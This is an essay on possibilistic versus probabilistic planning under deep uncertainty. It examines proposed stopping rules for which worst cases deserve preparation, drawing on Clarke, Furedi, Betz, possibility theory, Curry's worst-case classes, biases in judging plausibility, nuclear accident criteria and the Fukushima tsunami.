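# Stopping rules for possibilistic planning: which conceivable worst cases deserve preparation

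## What is possibilistic planning, and why is it said to have no limit?

Possibilistic planning starts from what could happen and how bad it would be, rather than how likely it is. A city plans this way if it buys rescue boats because a levee might fail, without first estimating the chance of failure. The usual alternative is probabilism, the view that rational planning weighs every outcome by its probability. If a flood would cost £500 million and has a 1-in-100 chance of happening in any year, a probabilist treats it as an expected loss of £5 million a year and compares that with the yearly cost of a higher wall.

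Most planners combine probabilistic and possibilistic planning, but they disagree about what to do when nobody can estimate the probabilities. Decision theorists speak of risk when planners know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and of deep uncertainty when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the right model. In *Radical uncertainty*, the economist John Kay (2016) similarly distinguishes low-probability events in the tail of a known distribution from extreme events that nobody had imagined before they happened. He thinks crises usually come from the second kind.

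Possibilism is most attractive under deep uncertainty, because a planner can start work without the missing probabilities. It is also most open to abuse there, since almost anything could happen. A planner who may not ask how likely a scenario is needs some other reason to leave it out. Critics say possibilism has no stopping rule, which is a stated test for deciding which conceivable worst cases a planner may leave out.

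### Clarke's case for possibilism

The sociologist Lee Clarke made the case for possibilism in a book, *Worst Cases* (2005), and then in an article. The book describes worst-case thinking as thinking that "emphasizes consequences over probabilities". A planner who thinks this way might ask what would happen if terrorists commandeered four airplanes at once, or if the power grid went down for six months.

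Clarke's argument is partly statistical. In *Possibilistic Thinking* (2008), he complained that scholars tend to define rational thought in terms of probability theory, although disasters, especially large ones, have no meaningful distribution of events that approximates a normal curve. In an extract from the book quoted on the blog idiolect, he says that disasters have no "average events" and asks how anyone could talk about a normal distribution of extreme ones.

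This conflates not following a normal curve with not following any curve. Statisticians have whole families of distributions for rare extremes. *Statistics Breakthrough May Help Scientists Calculate Likelihood of Worst-Case Scenarios* (2021), published on the Columbia Climate School's news site State of the Planet, reported a new method for extracting information about rare but highly consequential events from sparse data. Some of Clarke's own examples suit such methods. *Short Cuts*, in the London Review of Books, repeats his story of an asteroid as big as a football pitch that missed Earth by 75,000 miles in June 2002. Astronomers can count near misses and geologists can count craters, so they can estimate roughly how often asteroids strike. Before September 2001, nobody had a comparable count for the simultaneous hijacking of four planes. Clarke's premise therefore holds for some large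 disasters but not others, and it supports possibilism only where the uncertainty is deep.

He also argues that consequences deserve weight of their own. In *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, he says that airline passengers board because they know a crash is extremely unlikely, but are also aware of what a serious failure at cruising altitude would mean for them. "It is reasonable to worry about both," he says. His other example is life insurance, whose buyers will probably not die today but in effect bet the insurance company that they will. People call those who don't buy it irresponsible.

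Both examples are consistent with probabilistic reasoning. Passengers board because the probability of disaster is low. Life insurers set premiums from mortality tables, which are about as good a record of probabilities as anyone has, and buying a policy makes sense because losing a breadwinner hurts a family far more than paying the premiums does. A planner under deep uncertainty has to consider a separate precaution against every misfortune anyone can describe, with no such tables to help judge which ones are worth taking.

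Clarke has a stronger case with events that had no precedent. He quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's remark that "things that have never happened before happen all the time", and asks who would now say that we should have ignored Chernobyl or 9/11. Nobody would, but he is asking after the event. In 2000 the hijacking of four planes was one of very many unprecedented possibilities, most of which have still not happened, and Sagan's remark would not have helped anyone pick it out. Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, is a different case. Clarke calls it "predictable and predicted", since engineers already had ways of keeping the water out and researchers could say how many residents would not leave. That is a fair criticism of the officials, but not of probabilism or the use of statistics, since a probabilist with the same reports would have told the officials to act.

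Clarke wants possibilistic thinking to "balance" probabilistic thinking, not replace it. In the 2008 article, he says that it highlights consequences while "not ignoring their likelihood of occurrence". In *Disaster Could Have Been Far Worse, Says Sociologist*, an interview with The Chronicle of Higher Education after Katrina, he imagined evacuating New Orleans for a storm that then turns towards Tampa, and conceded that acting on a possibilistic approach "is going to cost us".

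So he saw that the approach needed some discipline. The abstract of the 2008 article ends by proposing "several conceptual tools" for this but does not name them. A summary on the journal's page for the issue, Mack (2008), *Disasters*, mentions analytical tools that let people assess their vulnerability to a disaster despite its low probability. The book gives a better idea of his method. According to its chapter summaries, *Worst Cases* explains how to tell a good "what if" from a bad one. In his notes on *Worst Case Disasters of the Past*, he says his tool is the counterfactual, a supposition about how a past event might have gone otherwise.

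His best example is a fire. In July 2001 a train carrying dangerous materials caught fire in a tunnel in Baltimore, and only luck, in Clarke's view, prevented major loss of life. Suppose that the train had been carrying high-level nuclear waste. On the most conservative estimates the fire burned at 1,500 degrees Fahrenheit for twenty-four hours, while the rule of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required waste containers to withstand 1,475 degrees for thirty minutes. Clarke changes one fact about an event that did happen, holds the rest fixed and compares the result with a published standard. A sceptic can check every part of this, and nobody has to estimate a probability to see that the standard did not cover that fire. (Whether stronger containers are worth their price is another matter. To settle that, most people would want to know how often waste trains go through tunnels.)

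The method works less well without a near miss to start from. In 1977 two Boeing 747s collided on the island of Tenerife, killing 583 people. Clarke counts perhaps a dozen things that had to go wrong, and says the crash would have been averted if any one of them had gone right. He calls this the "small causes problem". The counterfactual is easy to state in hindsight, but a planner in 1976 did not have the list of conditions. Even with the list, the planner would have faced 4,096 combinations of a dozen conditions, each present or absent, and on Clarke's account only one combination ends in the collision.

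Clarke's imagined futures show how long such chains can get. In one, an asteroid explodes over Karachi with the force of a five-megaton nuclear weapon, Pakistani officers take it for an Indian attack, and millions more people die in a five-minute war. Each step is physically possible, but that does not settle whether Pakistan should prepare for it. A reviewer for Christianity Today objected that Clarke uses "worst cases" for everything from the explosion of the Hindenburg to human extinction, and that "a notion so elastic has little purchase".

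### Furedi's objection, and his two cases

Frank Furedi, a sociologist at the University of Kent, turned this complaint into a general critique. In *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* (2009), he wrote that possibilists' principal question, "what can possibly go wrong", "continually invites the answer 'everything'". He adds that people come to treat what can go wrong as what is likely to go wrong. He argues that once they detach risk from probability, they have nothing left to calculate, so they rely on intuition and feeling and treat ignorance as a reason to act. He borrows the term "you never knowism" from two other critics, Friedman and Sapolsky, to describe the habit of planning around what we do not know.

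Furedi may be a little unfair to Clarke. He quotes Clarke as concluding that "we ought to prepare for possible untoward events", while the London Review of Books gives what looks like the same sentence as "we ought to prepare more for possibilities of untoward events". The "more" matters because a planner can prepare more and then stop, but it still leaves open how much more to prepare and for which events.

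Furedi's gravest case is the Iraq war. In February 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, was asked about evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. He replied that the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The National Security Strategy of that September stated that the greater the threat, the greater the risk of inaction, even if the time and place of the enemy's attack remain uncertain. In October President Bush said that America could not wait for "the final proof", which might come as a mushroom cloud, and that it had "every reason to assume the worst". Furedi sees in these statements the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction against serious or irreversible harm. A government was now using it to justify an invasion, as environmentalists had used it to justify regulation. In *Worst-Case Thinking*,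 the security writer Bruce Schneier (2010) makes a similar point about Rumsfeld's remark. He argues that when people fill their ignorance with imagination, they can treat that ignorance as a call to action, and that acting as if the gun is about to go off risks a dangerous escalation.

How much of this is the fault of possibilism? Officials who wanted the war asked what could go wrong if they waited. A consistent possibilist would also have asked what could go wrong if they invaded, and could have filled as many pages. Furedi himself cites the terrorism scholar Jessica Stern, who called the tilt an "action bias" and judged that the precautionary approach to Iraq had made the world more dangerous. Applied to both options, the method would not have recommended the war. It would not have recommended against it either. There was a catastrophe to imagine on each side, and without some measure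 of how credible each one was, nobody could say which list was worse. This seems a more serious difficulty than the one Furedi presses, and it survives even if everyone involved is honest. (Defenders of cost-benefit analysis bring a related objection against precaution in general, that precautions have costs and dangers of their own.)

His other case is the millennium bug, the fear that at midnight on 31 December 1999 computer programs would behave as if the year were 1900. The Gartner Group, a consultancy, predicted that 30 per cent of companies worldwide would experience a critical software failure. The Wall Street economist Edward Yardeni thought the bug could cause a famine in the United States, and a Pentagon consultant would not rule out social collapse on the scale of Rwanda or Bosnia. Lloyd's of London declined to insure ships without a certificate of compliance. Furedi says governments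 and firms spent hundreds of billions of dollars. He quotes an IT commentator, Larry Seltzer, who suspected "a lot of deception" motivated by consulting fees but also thought that many experienced people with no money at stake sincerely believed in the danger.

It is harder to tell whether the money was wasted than Furedi allows. Civilisation did not collapse on 1 January 2000, but that could be because the danger was small or because the repairs worked, as defenders of the spending maintain. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing organisations that repaired their systems with similar ones that did not, which Furedi does not do. He relies on sceptics who point to the consultants' profits. Those profits show that consultants had a motive to exaggerate, but there could still have been real faults to fix.

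Some experts at the time also called the bug an "unknown unknown", which was odd, because everyone knew the date and the fault. A programmer could look for the fault by setting a machine's clock forward. Nobody knew how far the failures would spread, and the talk of famine and social collapse depended on a long series of further steps that no such test could check. A planner could have taken the date fault seriously without stockpiling for famine. Because Furedi treats the whole scare as one piece of possibilistic thinking, we learn less from his example than we might about where a sensible possibilist would have stopped.

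### The no-limit argument

Put as an argument, the objection does not depend on either case:

- There is no end to the harms that people can conceive.
- Each preparation costs money and attention, and planners have limited amounts of both.
- Possibilists rank harms by their consequences alone.
- So possibilists must either demand preparation for everything, which nobody can afford, or pick some harms and drop the rest for reasons that their own method does not supply.

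A planner can't simply begin with the worst harm and work down until the money runs out, because the list has no worst entry. "Worst cases can always be worse," as Clarke says, so someone can always add a worse one. Even if human extinction is as bad as things can get, there are endlessly many conceivable routes to it, and ranking by consequence leaves them all tied. A planner who works down such a list spends the whole budget on extinction scenarios and has none left for smaller disasters such as floods.

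In practice, planners then choose worst cases on some other basis, often vividness. Furedi notes that on the day gunmen attacked Mumbai, British newspapers were reporting that a terrorist strike could infect Britain with bird flu. Or planners cap spending without choosing which cases to prepare for. He mentions a US Homeland Security risk manager who could suggest little for unknown unknowns except a ten per cent contingency, without knowing where anyone would spend it. This limits spending, but it leaves unexplained why the figure should be ten per cent rather than two or forty.

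Clarke would presumably reject the claim that possibilists rank scenarios by consequence alone, since he says they do not ignore likelihood. This reply is fair, but if likelihood helps decide which scenarios count, possibilists need some way to judge it. Clarke turned to possibilities because large disasters don't provide a usable probability distribution, so he needs a way to judge likelihood that requires less than a distribution. Much of the later work on stopping rules is an attempt to find such a method.

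Supporters of these proposals reject different parts of the argument. Some writers reject ranking scenarios by consequence alone. They grade possibilities, so that a planner can rank a scenario by how seriously possible it is as well as by how bad it would be. Advocates of a de minimis threshold, a probability below which planners ignore a risk however large the harm, also reject ranking by consequence alone, and they openly reintroduce probability. Under mechanism-based screening, planners consider a scenario only if someone can state each causal step to the harm and each step is consistent with known constraints. Supporters of this screening accept that people can conceive of endless harms, but deny that all of them deserve a planner's attention.

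Planners who use robust decision-making compare whole plans, so they never have to rank harms by how bad they are. They test the plans against a scenario ensemble, which is a large set of computed futures, choose one that does acceptably across it, and look for the conditions in which that plan fails. Capability-based planners reject the argument's unstated assumption that every harm needs its own preparation. Spare hospital beds, for example, are useful in both a flood and an epidemic.

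Returning to probabilism would not fully remove the difficulty, because probabilists also face Pascalian demands, which are claims on resources based on a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous stake.

### Four tests for a stopping rule

Any fool can stop somewhere. For a rule to be worth having, it needs good answers to four questions:

- Does it exclude anything?
- Does it rely on probabilities that its supporters claim to do without?
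- Would it have excluded disasters that then happened?
- Can an interested party manipulate it?

A rule that planners have used shows how the tests work. Tsuneo Futami, who directed the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in the late 1990s, explained after the 2011 disaster that he and his colleagues could work only on precedent, that there was no precedent, and that "the thought of a tsunami never crossed my mind". In a passage reproduced in antidismal's *Risk v. uncertainty* (2011), the sociologist Charles Perrow calls this a classic failure to take a possibilistic approach. Futami's words also describe a stopping rule, which is to leave out whatever has no precedent. The rule excludes a great deal and requires no explicit probabilities, though it may rest on a hidden estimate that what has not happened yet is unlikely to happen soon. It fails badly on the disasters that then happened. Whoever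 applies it also decides what counts as a precedent, including whether an earlier wave must have struck the same site or just the same coast, and how many centuries back to look. A plant operator has an obvious interest in defining precedent narrowly.

Testing a rule against past disasters can make it look worse than it is, because in hindsight we remember the excluded scenarios that came true and forget the far larger number that did not. A rule that admitted every scenario would pass this test perfectly but fail the first one. A rule should therefore get credit for admitting Fukushima only if it would also have excluded most of the scenarios that never happened.

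People can manipulate a stopping rule in either direction. Consultants who sell repairs and governments that want a war gain from a loose rule, while operators and regulators who would have to pay for precautions gain from a strict one. The London Review of Books reports Clarke's complaint that governments often try to hide behind probabilities, and he has written elsewhere about "fantasy documents", plans that organisations use to convince audiences that dangerous systems are safe. A rule without numbers is not necessarily harder to manipulate than a probability estimate, because someone still has to judge whether a mechanism is credible or a possibility serious, and that person may work for the plant.

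## Can possibilities be graded without probabilities?

A planner who calls a disaster possible may mean any of three things:

- Someone can describe it without contradiction, so it is conceivable.
- It is consistent with what we know. The philosopher Isaac Levi called this a "serious possibility".
- The world really leaves it open, whatever anyone knows or believes.

In *Possibility, chance and necessity*, the philosopher D. H. Mellor (1999) uses coin tosses to distinguish what is conceivable, what has a chance of happening, and what the evidence leaves open. We can conceive of a coin landing on its edge even if it has no chance of doing so. A toss that landed tails could have landed heads, although anyone who saw the result has evidence that rules heads out.

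As Furedi complained, conceivability sets no limit on planning. Real possibility would set a better one, but planners have no separate way to find out what is really possible. Betz (2016) points out in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* that calling something really possible means saying that it is consistent with our knowledge and that our knowledge includes everything there is to know about it. Nobody planning under deep uncertainty can claim such complete knowledge.

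Most attempts to grade possibilities start from consistency with what we know, but people who know very little will find almost everything consistent with what they know. Katzav, in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, imagines that a six-year-old neighbour has been hacking into another child's offline Minecraft world at night, while the computer is off, and improving the graphics. A six-year-old knows nothing about hacking that would rule this out.

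### Betz's classification and his dilemma

Gregor Betz, a philosopher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, sorts scenarios by what people have managed to show about them. A scenario is a verified possibility if someone has shown it to be consistent with our background knowledge, and a falsified one if someone has shown it to be inconsistent. That leaves the unverified possibilities, which people have described without settling either way. (To verify a possibility in this sense is only to show that the scenario is consistent with what we know, which is much less than showing that it will happen.)

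Betz (2010), in *What's the worst case?*, says that scientists face a dilemma if they can only call a scenario possible or not possible. They have to put unverified scenarios in one group or the other, and either choice is a mistake.

In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published a range for future sea-level rise. According to *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (Betz 2016), the panel took the range entirely from climate models that were known to omit the melting of the polar ice sheets. Larger rises fell outside the range because no model had produced them, but a reader could easily take their absence as evidence that they would not happen. *What range of future scenarios should climate policy be based on?* (Betz 2009) calls the method of including only what models have produced modal verificationism, and judges it unfit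 for policy advice.

If they let the unverified scenarios in, they are using what Betz calls modal falsificationism, in which a scenario stays until someone refutes it. He thinks this is the sounder method despite its limitations. It can widen the range considerably. Curry (2010), discussing Betz's argument, doubted whether even a carbon dioxide concentration of 1,370 parts per million in 2100, over three times today's level, was high enough to count as a "barely feasible" scenario. The method also admits any scenario that nobody has taken the trouble to refute, which would include Clarke's five-minute war over Karachi.

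Refuting a scenario is also harder than it sounds. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, some people feared it would create tiny black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth. The collider's safety group replied that no consistent physical theory allows microscopic black holes that are both stable and able to draw in matter. Betz thinks the collider is presumably safe but calls the argument a fallacy, because a consistent theory that nobody has thought of yet might allow such black holes. By that standard, physicists could hardly falsify any scenario.

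Verifying a possibility is also hard, because climate, energy and economic models all contain assumptions that their builders know to be false. A model can therefore produce an outcome without showing that it is consistent with our knowledge. Betz admits that this looks devastating for scenario analysis as scientists now practise it. If he is right, few scenarios about complicated systems can be shown to be possible or impossible, and nearly everything a planner worries about is an unverified possibility.

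In *Varieties of Possibility*, Betz (2009) proposes that scientists tell decision-makers which kind of possibility each scenario is, instead of using a single word for all of them. This is good advice for scientists, who then don't have to choose a single cutoff, but whoever pays for the levee still has to choose one. Suppose engineers have verified that a one-metre surge is possible but haven't verified that a two-metre surge is. A planner who wants the option with the least bad worst outcome has to know which surge to treat as the worst, and Betz's labels don't settle that. He acknowledges that his scheme raises doubts about the standard rules for rational decisions. As a stopping rule, it excludes only scenarios that someone has falsified.

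Katzav would tighten the definition. He counts a scenario as possible if we don't know it to be false and it is consistent with knowledge that at least roughly captures how things work in the area concerned. Establishing this requires showing that circumstances and laws or mechanisms similar to the actual ones could bring the scenario about. This test excludes the Minecraft hacker, but it is close to requiring a mechanism and can lead planners to set aside a scenario that later evidence supports. Katzav's own example shows this. In the 1970s and 1980s, climate models were too crude to show whether carbon dioxide emissions would delay the next ice age, so he thinks it would have been unwise to take specific estimates of the delay seriously. Since the early 1990s, good evidence has built up that emissions may well delay it. The wait harmed nobody because ice ages come slowly, but a faster danger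 would have left planners less time to correct the mistake.

### Degrees of possibility and degrees of surprise

Betz's labels cannot rank one unverified scenario above another. Possibility theory, which Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed from earlier work by Lotfi Zadeh, tries to do this with numbers. Each outcome gets a degree of possibility between 0 and 1. A degree of 1 means that nothing we know stands in its way, 0 means that we reject it as impossible, and at least one outcome must get a 1. For any event A, the theory then defines two measures:

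- The possibility of A, written Π(A), is the highest degree among the outcomes that make A true.
- The necessity of A, written N(A), is 1 − Π(not A). It is high only if every alternative to A is hard to believe.

The probabilities of two exclusive outcomes add up, but their possibilities do not. If a minor flood has possibility 0.9 and a levee breach 0.8, then "a minor flood or a breach" has possibility 0.9. On the usual reading, the two measures put limits on the probability P(A):

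N(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ Π(A)

In an invented example, engineers in two towns each find a soft spot in their town's levee and cannot tell how deep it goes. Both teams assign the same degrees of possibility to what could happen in the coming winter, although the true probabilities differ greatly between the towns.

| Outcome | Possibility in both towns | Probability in Eastham | Probability in Westham |
|---|---|---|---|
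| No flood | 1 | 94% | 30% |
| Minor flood | 0.9 | 5% | 10% |
| Levee breach | 0.8 | 1% | 60% |

A winter without floods is fully possible, so the necessity of a breach is 1 − 1 = 0, and its probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 80 per cent. Eastham's 1 per cent is within these limits, so a low probability can coexist with a high possibility. Westham's 60 per cent is also within them, so the limits don't distinguish the two towns, although the difference would matter to most people living there. A low possibility is far more informative. If the engineers could justify a degree of 0.02 for the breach, its probability could be no higher than 2 per cent.

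The limits also depend on the requirement that some outcome has a possibility of 1. Lawson (2026), in *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps*, drops this requirement for storm forecasts so that forecasters can admit that they don't trust any of their outcomes. In one example, a forecaster gives 0.3 to no storm risk, 0.5 to each of the two mildest risk categories and 0 to the three severe ones. The ordinary formula then makes each severe category impossible yet gives it a necessity of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is absurd. Lawson avoids this by rescaling the numbers before computing necessity, and he reports the shortfall from 1 separately as a measure of ignorance. A planner would benefit from checking the shortfall, because when it is large the zeros may not deserve much trust.

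The British economist G. L. S. Shackle had earlier proposed grading events by how surprised we would be if they happened. An event that would cause no surprise is fully possible, and one that would cause maximum surprise is impossible. If we measure surprise from 0 to 1, it equals 1 minus the degree of possibility.

Under Shackle's rule for combining events, the surprise of A and B together is the surprise of A or the surprise of B once A has happened, whichever is larger. So a chain of events is no more surprising than its most surprising step. A chain of twelve independent steps, each with an even chance, has a probability of 1 in 4,096. But if no step would surprise anyone after the ones before it, the rule assigns the whole chain no surprise. This matters for worst cases because a far-fetched scenario can pass as unsurprising if it is described as a series of small, natural steps.

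### Curry's three worst cases

In later work the climate scientist Judith Curry turned these ideas into something closer to a stopping rule. She places outcomes on a scale of possibility. At the top are outcomes with strong support from both theory and evidence, and near the bottom, below 0.1, are the "borderline impossible" ones, where people dispute whether the outcome is consistent with background knowledge at all. She then defines three kinds of worst case by the assumptions that go into them:

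- A conceivable worst case sets every input to a model at its worst-case value, above the 90th or 95th percentile, and does not survive attempts to refute it.
- A possible worst case uses several borderline-impossible inputs but does survive.
- A plausible worst case uses at most one borderline-impossible input.

Curry says that conceivable worst cases are of academic interest only, and that policy should concern itself with the possible and plausible ones. Unlike Betz's scheme, this excludes a lot, and it gives people who disagree something definite to check. She cites a survey that asked 90 experts what level they thought sea-level rise had an 83 per cent chance of staying below if the world warmed by 4.5°C. Most of the answers agreed with the IPCC's figure of around one metre, but six experts put the level above 2.5 metres, and one of those put it above six. Asking which assumptions produced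 the estimate above six metres seems more useful than taking an average.

Curry points out some weaknesses in counting assumptions. An extreme input that hardly affects the result should not count against the scenario. Extreme inputs can also interact, and she notes that they might cancel out. She recommends testing how much each one contributes to the extreme result.

Interaction is more dangerous when several extreme assumptions share a cause. If three inputs each reach an extreme level 5 per cent of the time and are independent, all three do so together with a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. If one event drives all three, the probability is 1 in 20. Both scenarios contain three extreme assumptions, so neither would qualify as "plausible" under Curry's rule. At Fukushima, a single earthquake cut the plant off from the grid and caused the wave that flooded the backup generators.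 A planner who counted the loss of the grid and the loss of the generators as two separate borderline assumptions would have overlooked their shared cause.

The count also depends on the analyst, who can move a scenario up or down a class by merging two assumptions into one or splitting one into two. Expert disagreement can also change a scenario's class, because Curry classes an outcome as borderline impossible when experts seriously disagree about whether it can happen. A company that wants to play down a danger may need only a few reputable dissenters to get it into that class, and a campaigner with a few supporting experts can move a scenario up from impossible to borderline impossible even if everyone else thinks it can't happen.

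Her rule also fits badly with the theory behind it. She cites Shackle's rule for combinations, under which two unlikely assumptions are no more surprising together than the more surprising of the two. If only that rule applied, a second borderline assumption need not make a scenario less credible, and there would be little point in counting such assumptions. Counting them makes sense if a scenario becomes less likely as they accumulate, which is how probabilities behave. The percentiles she uses to identify extreme inputs are also statements of probability.

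### How reliable are judgements of plausibility?

All of these grades depend on someone's judgement of how credible a scenario is. Scenario writers produce detail, and experiments on judged probability suggest that detail distorts such judgements.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had been a philosophy student and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer description cannot be more probable, but 85 per cent of the students chose it.

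In another of their experiments, which is closer to planning, they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of that suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average (geometric mean) estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the two events together. Adding the invasion made the forecast seem more than three times as likely, although an extra event cannot raise a forecast's probability.

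Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow found a related effect in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001). They asked experts how likely it had been, at successive moments of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, that the crisis would end in more violence than it did. Experts who first broke the violent endings down into more specific ones, for example by how far the fighting spread, judged a violent ending more likely than the others did.

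Participants in these experiments estimated probabilities, but it seems fairly safe to extend the results to grades of possibility. In possibility theory, too, a combination of events cannot score higher than either event alone, so the forecasters' answers would also have been mistakes on that scale. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people asked about probability tend to judge how well a description fits their picture of a person or a situation. That is close to judging whether the description is plausible, which is what experts are asked to do under the grading schemes.

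The missile crisis result is harder to interpret, because spelling out the routes to war may have inflated the experts' estimates, or it may have reminded them of real dangers they had overlooked. In the second case, a planner who avoided detailed scenarios to avoid the bias would also lose the reminder. As a simple precaution, a planner can have a separate group grade a shorter version of each scenario, with some steps removed. The shorter version must be at least as possible as the full one, so if it gets a lower grade, the story's detail has affected the grades.

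### Are the grades just rough probabilities?

Corey Dethier (2023), in *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models*, argues that scientists who report only possibilities discard information. Climate models since the 1970s have predicted well how temperature responds to greenhouse gases, so their results are evidence about which futures are more likely. He allows that advice to policymakers might reasonably be limited to what is and isn't possible, and compares this to rounding. On this view, a grade of possibility is a heavily rounded probability. A scientist may round a final measurement to avoid false precision, but rounding at every stage of a calculation can lead to the wrong answer.

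Katzav denies this and gives a good example. We can reasonably give a supervolcanic eruption before 2100 a low probability because we know that such eruptions are rare. Scientists have suggested that tall ice cliffs in Antarctica could become unstable and add substantially to sea-level rise by 2100, but the evidence is limited and conflicting, and researchers expect it to change a lot. Giving both events a probability of 1 per cent would hide that we understand supervolcanic eruptions much better than ice-cliff instability.

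He also shows what goes wrong when people treat a degree of possibility as an upper limit on probability. The IPCC had judged it at least 66 per cent likely that, on a path of high emissions, the sea would rise by between 0.52 and 0.98 metres by 2100. A team led by Le Cozannet gave that range a possibility of 1 and gave values outside it at most 0.34, which is the probability left over. The team therefore rated a rise of more than 0.98 metres as only partly possible, but a probability of up to 34 per cent is too high for anyone building a sea wall to ignore. Any errors in the IPCC's 66 per cent also carried over into the team's numbers, and avoiding such errors had been one of the possibilists' aims.

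Dethier and Katzav disagree partly about how far to trust climate models, and the answer may differ from one quantity to another. A good record on global temperature is little reason to trust models on the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north. Models from around 2010 simulated a collapse of those currents this century only when given about ten times as much fresh water as the best estimates of what caused past collapses. If every model shares a fault like that, their agreement is weak evidence. In possibility theory, ten models that agree on an outcome make it no more possible than one does, which is sensible when the models share a fault. But the same rule also gives no weight to agreement among sound models, so Dethier's complaint stands for quantities that the models predict well.

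Katzav seems right that grades can record how good the evidence is, which a single probability leaves out. But it doesn't follow that planners can use grades to exclude scenarios without relying on probability. If a planner drops a scenario because its low grade means that it is unlikely, the planner is relying on a probability, however rough. If the low grade means only that the evidence is thin, dropping the scenario repeats the mistake with the sea-level range of 2001. People who write about plausibility tend to shift between these two meanings. Hopster, writing about how moral values may change, wants futurists to exclude possibilities that "do not stand a serious chance" of becoming actual, which sounds like a test of probability. He adds that there has been little reflection on what such a requirement amounts to.

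Katzav's partial answer is that some possibilities deserve research before they deserve action. Antarctic ice cliffs are a good candidate, since a few years of study might settle a lot and a city can probably wait that long. This answer helps less with dangers that could arrive before the research is finished.

A planner may need probabilities even to drop falsified scenarios, those inconsistent with what we know, because we are sometimes wrong about what we know. Mellor notes that someone who gives a claim a probability of zero and updates by the standard Bayesian rule will not change their mind in response to any later evidence short of proof. A planner who wants to learn from surprises should therefore give even a falsified scenario some small probability, and then needs a reason for ignoring a probability that small.

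## Can a probability cut-off draw the line?

Nuclear regulators have had to choose which small probabilities to ignore since the 1950s, and at first they did so without numbers. In the United States, they called the worst accident that experts could credibly expect at a reactor the "maximum credible accident", and required a design and a site that would protect the public if it happened. Anything worse was considered "incredible", and builders did not have to design for it.

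The method gave definite answers. According to *The Commercial Demand is Born*, engineers used the maximum credible accident to calculate how much empty land a reactor needed and how large the thinly populated zone around it should be. The dose limits for anyone in that zone were 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and a few hundred rem to the whole body can kill.) The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which promoted and regulated nuclear power, published its siting rules in April 1962.

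*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes a 1957 estimate that a reactor accident would cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of damage if the reactor lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. The AEC polled experts and put the probability at around 1 in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. In 1966 experts realised that a molten core might break through the containment in the large reactors then awaiting permits. The industry proposed making the emergency cooling so reliable that a meltdown would no longer be "credible", and an AEC task force agreed. An industry association declared research into extreme accidents unnecessary because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur".

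### Farmer's curve

In 1967 the British nuclear safety expert F. R. Farmer argued that no logical test separates credible accidents from incredible ones, since an accident that looks incredible may consist of several ordinary faults that happen together. The 1977 Tenerife collision fits this description. Farmer wanted engineers to study "a spectrum of events with associated probabilities and associated consequences", and to hold each accident to a limit that depends on its size.

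Griesmeyer and Okrent, in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, describe the limit as a line on a chart. One axis shows how much radioactive iodine-131 an accident releases, in curies, and the other shows how often the accident may happen. Both scales go up in factors of ten, and the line has a slope of −1.5. The permitted frequency f for a release of size C is therefore

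f = k / C^1.5

where k sets the height of the line. A release ten times larger must be about 32 times rarer. Later British papers used a slope of −1, so that a release ten times larger need only be ten times rarer. The table starts both lines from an invented limit of 1 in 100 a year for a release of 1,000 curies.

| Release (curies) | Yearly limit, slope −1.5 | Yearly limit, slope −1 |
|---|---|---|
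| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 100,000 |

With a slope of −1, frequency times release is the same all along the line. Farmer made his line steeper because he believed the public minds one large accident more than many small ones. Either slope is defensible, and no measurement could show which is right.

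Farmer's line does not class any accident as incredible. A designer can stop working on an accident of any size once its frequency falls below the line. But someone has to estimate a frequency for every accident, including those the older method gave no frequency for. Beninson and Lindell, in *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities*, accept that such curves can show that certain foreseen risks are unacceptable. However, an accident that nobody has foreseen does not appear on the chart.

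### Fukushima and the design basis

Designers still rely partly on the older method of protecting a plant against a specified set of accidents and natural hazards, called the design basis. Events outside it get less attention or none. TEPCO, the operator of Fukushima Daiichi, had assumed that the largest tsunami would be about six metres high. Reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground ten metres above the sea. On 11 March 2011 the water rose to about fourteen metres and flooded the emergency generators and switchgear, and three reactors melted down.

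The Fukushima Daiichi accident doesn't quite fit its common description as a case of planners ignoring a tiny probability, because the best-known estimate was not tiny. In 2002 a Japanese government panel put the chance of a tsunami earthquake of about magnitude 8, somewhere along the trench off the coast, at roughly 20 per cent in thirty years. If only a tenth of that chance applied to the stretch that threatened the plant, it would still be 2 per cent in thirty years, or about 1 in 1,500 a year, hundreds of times higher than a cut-off of 1 in a million. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that such an earthquake could send a wave of up to 15.7 metres to the site. The company doubted the panel's estimate and asked for more study.

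Applying a numerical cut-off to the panel's figure would have kept the tsunami in the plan. TEPCO in effect excluded the tsunami by deciding that the figure was not good enough to act on, and a firmer cut-off would not have prevented that decision.

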